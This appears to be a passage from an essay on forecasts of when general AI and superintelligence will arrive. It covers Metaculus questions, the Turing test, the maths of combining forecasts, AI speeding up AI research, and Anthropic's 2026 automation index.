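- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

Manifold's copy of the question for traders, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes the criteria as achievable by "at least some humans". This is a higher standard than the earlier question's, which was what a typical graduate could do. No single person is likely to meet the criteria, because MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and very few people would score 75% on all of them.

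The two-hour test is as long as each interview in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. Robotics may be further off. In early 2025, the forum post *Forecasting AGI* called it the probable limiting factor because programming ability was improving much faster. No model managed to load a washing machine in the 2026 robot experiments, which suggests that robotics is still the limiting factor.

*Forecasting AGI* pointed out that most of the best models had never been tested on APPS, and that errors in its exercises might make the required score of 90% impossible. If the official tests wrongly reject correct programs for 12% of the exercises, even a flawless programmer would score only 88%.

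A system could also meet all four criteria without being able to do a job, since none of them requires weeks of independent work or an original discovery. Conversely, an AI might be able to do almost any intellectual work but fail the criteria because it can't yet build a model car. *Forecasting AGI* concluded that the question gives only a rough indication of when AGI will arrive, which seems right, especially for people who don't think human-level intelligence requires physical skills.

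This forecast has moved much more than the one for weakly general AI. In late October 2025 the median was June 2033, and the middle half of forecasts ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A year later the median of about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The expected gap between the two milestones shrank from more than five and a half years to a little over three.

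### 1.3 years after the silver test

In May 2020 Metaculus also asked how long it would take to get from a Turing test pass to AGI (*How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed*, 2020). The median answer from only 41 people is 1.3 years, and the middle half of their forecast runs from about 1.1 to 2.5 years.

Jones and Bergen announced GPT-4.5's pass at the end of March 2025. If that counts as passing the silver test, 1.3 years later is the middle of July 2026, and 2.5 years later is about October 2027. Metaculus had not accepted any system as general AI by the end of July 2026. Forecasters on the stricter question then expected one in October 2032. But Chen and his colleagues had argued in *Nature* five months earlier that human-level AI already existed, so by their definition the 41 forecasters were too cautious.

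The missed date is weak evidence against Metaculus's forecast, because half the probability lay beyond 1.3 years and a quarter lay beyond 2.5. A five-minute game against an untrained judge also isn't the silver test, so the forecast period may not have started yet.

But GPT-4.5's reliance on a persona prompt undermines the reasoning that probably led to such a short interval, which is that a machine needs nearly all of a person's abilities to pass, so AGI should follow soon after. A pass that depends so much on a persona can come long before the machine can do most human work, and there's no reason to expect a fixed interval between the two events.

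The 1.3-year forecast also fits badly with the larger forecasts. A weakly general system must be able to pass the silver test, so the silver test can't be passed later than weakly general AI arrives. The wait from the silver test to general AI should then be at least as long as the wait from weakly general AI to general AI, which is about three years in the other forecasts. The 41 forecasters may have had an easier definition of AGI in mind, or they may not have looked at the question for years.

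### From weakly general AI to superintelligence

The Metaculus user casens (2021) asked about the last stage in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. casens defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best human in that field. This is a little weaker than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since matching the best people is enough, but "any task" is very demanding because it includes surgery and plumbing as well as mathematics.

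| When people made the forecast | Forecasters | Median wait | Middle half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 283 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months |
| Late October 2025 | 332 | 32.8 months | 9 to 135 months |
| Late October 2026 | 357 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months |

The spread of the forecasts is more informative than the median, because quoting a median of 28 months alone makes the forecasters sound far more certain than they are. In the latest forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from about eight and a half months to nearly ten years. In Metaculus's July 2025 forecast, 1.2% of the probability was on a wait of less than a day, and 12.1% was on more than 50 years.

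Adding 28 months to September 2027 doesn't give a median date for superintelligence, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. The result would be January 2030, ten months before the forecast for general AI, although a superintelligent system should easily meet the criteria for general AI. Suppose two waits follow one another, and each is equally likely to last one, two or nine years, independently of the other. Each wait has a median of two years, but the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten years. When a wait has a small chance of being very long, adding medians usually gives too early a date. The error is smaller if the same causes would slow both stages.

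Earlier forecasts were harder to reconcile. A reader quoted in the discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed that Metaculus forecasts put general AI in 2038, eleven years after weakly general AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Another commenter called this an inconsistency that people had already pointed out at least twice. Different people answer each question, so the forecasts don't have to be consistent.

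A newer pair of answers also conflicts. In Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), about 240 people forecast the wait for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. An oracle should not take longer than a full superintelligence, because an AI that can do everything can presumably answer questions too. The median forecasts in autumn 2025 were consistent with this, since the oracle's was 21 or 22 months, shorter than the full system's. But the 75th percentile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for the full system, which wrongly implies that the oracle is more likely to take over twelve years.

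One commenter on the earlier inconsistency doubted that such forecasts have any value, because nobody has shown that crowds can predict unprecedented events decades away. Another replied that some people had foreseen the progress of language models much better than most. Both points are reasonable, but while the second is a reason to listen to individuals with good records, it doesn't show that a combined forecast from 357 people is accurate.

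The measured interval also depends on when someone confirms that a system is weakly general. If a company confirms this two years after earlier models could have met the criteria, the official interval to superintelligence will be two years shorter than the real one. A short interval might then reflect only a delay in testing models on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Why the wait might be short

Most arguments that superintelligence will soon follow weakly general AI rely on AI speeding up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Better AI does more of the research, the research produces still better AI, and each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

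In the comments on *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, one reader argued that people should forecast the full automation of AI research instead of the silver-prize test, because it would matter far more and would soon lead to a system that could pass. The post's author replied that automating research might be harder, since a program pretending to be human doesn't have to be a genius. The two milestones could therefore come in either order, so a Turing test result is weak evidence of how close we are to AI that improves AI.

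Suppose each improvement in the loop makes research *s* times as fast, and the next improvement takes *d* times as much work. Each step then takes *d/s* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *s* is greater than *d*. If *d* is greater, progress slows down, even though AI is helping.

Suppose superintelligence is four steps away, the first step takes 12 months, and each step takes twice as much work as the last.

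| Speed-up from each step | Length of the four steps in months | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 35 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 1.6 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 69 months |
| 1.33 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 98 months |

These numbers are invented, but the totals cover much of the middle half of the Metaculus forecast. Nobody has measured *s* and *d* well, so forecasters who agree completely about how good today's models are could still make forecasts that differ by years.

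### Why it might be long

AI can make research faster only to the extent that it speeds up every part of it. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *a* times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

With half the work automated, research can't go more than twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. The limit rises most as the last few tasks are automated, from ten times at 90% to a hundred times at 99%.

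Some of those tasks don't depend on thinking speed. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait if no chips are free. New chips and power stations take years to build. Choosing what to investigate may also stay hard to automate for a while. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too early on their most ambitious ideas.

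An AI that met Metaculus's definition could do any human task, so it would need excellent robots, which engineers have to test in the physical world. A feedback loop in software could therefore produce a superhuman programmer or mathematician years before it produced a system that met the definition.

### The evidence from 2026

The most direct measurement so far is Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures warrant some caution, but the rise would still be rapid even if they were off by a large amount.

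Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and a simple calculation shows why an observer shouldn't expect one yet. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude did its share ten times as fast as people, research would go 1.31 times as fast. The calculation treats the share of work that Claude leads as a share of working time, which may be wrong, and it ignores extra experiments that people would never have had time to run.

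For the same reason, the lack of a doubling in pace is only weak evidence against a short wait. The evidence would be much stronger if the share kept rising without the pace increasing. At a share of 75%, research could go up to four times as fast under the formula. If Anthropic reached that share and the pace still had not doubled, the likely explanations would be that chips or human decisions were holding the work back, or that each new improvement had become much harder to find.
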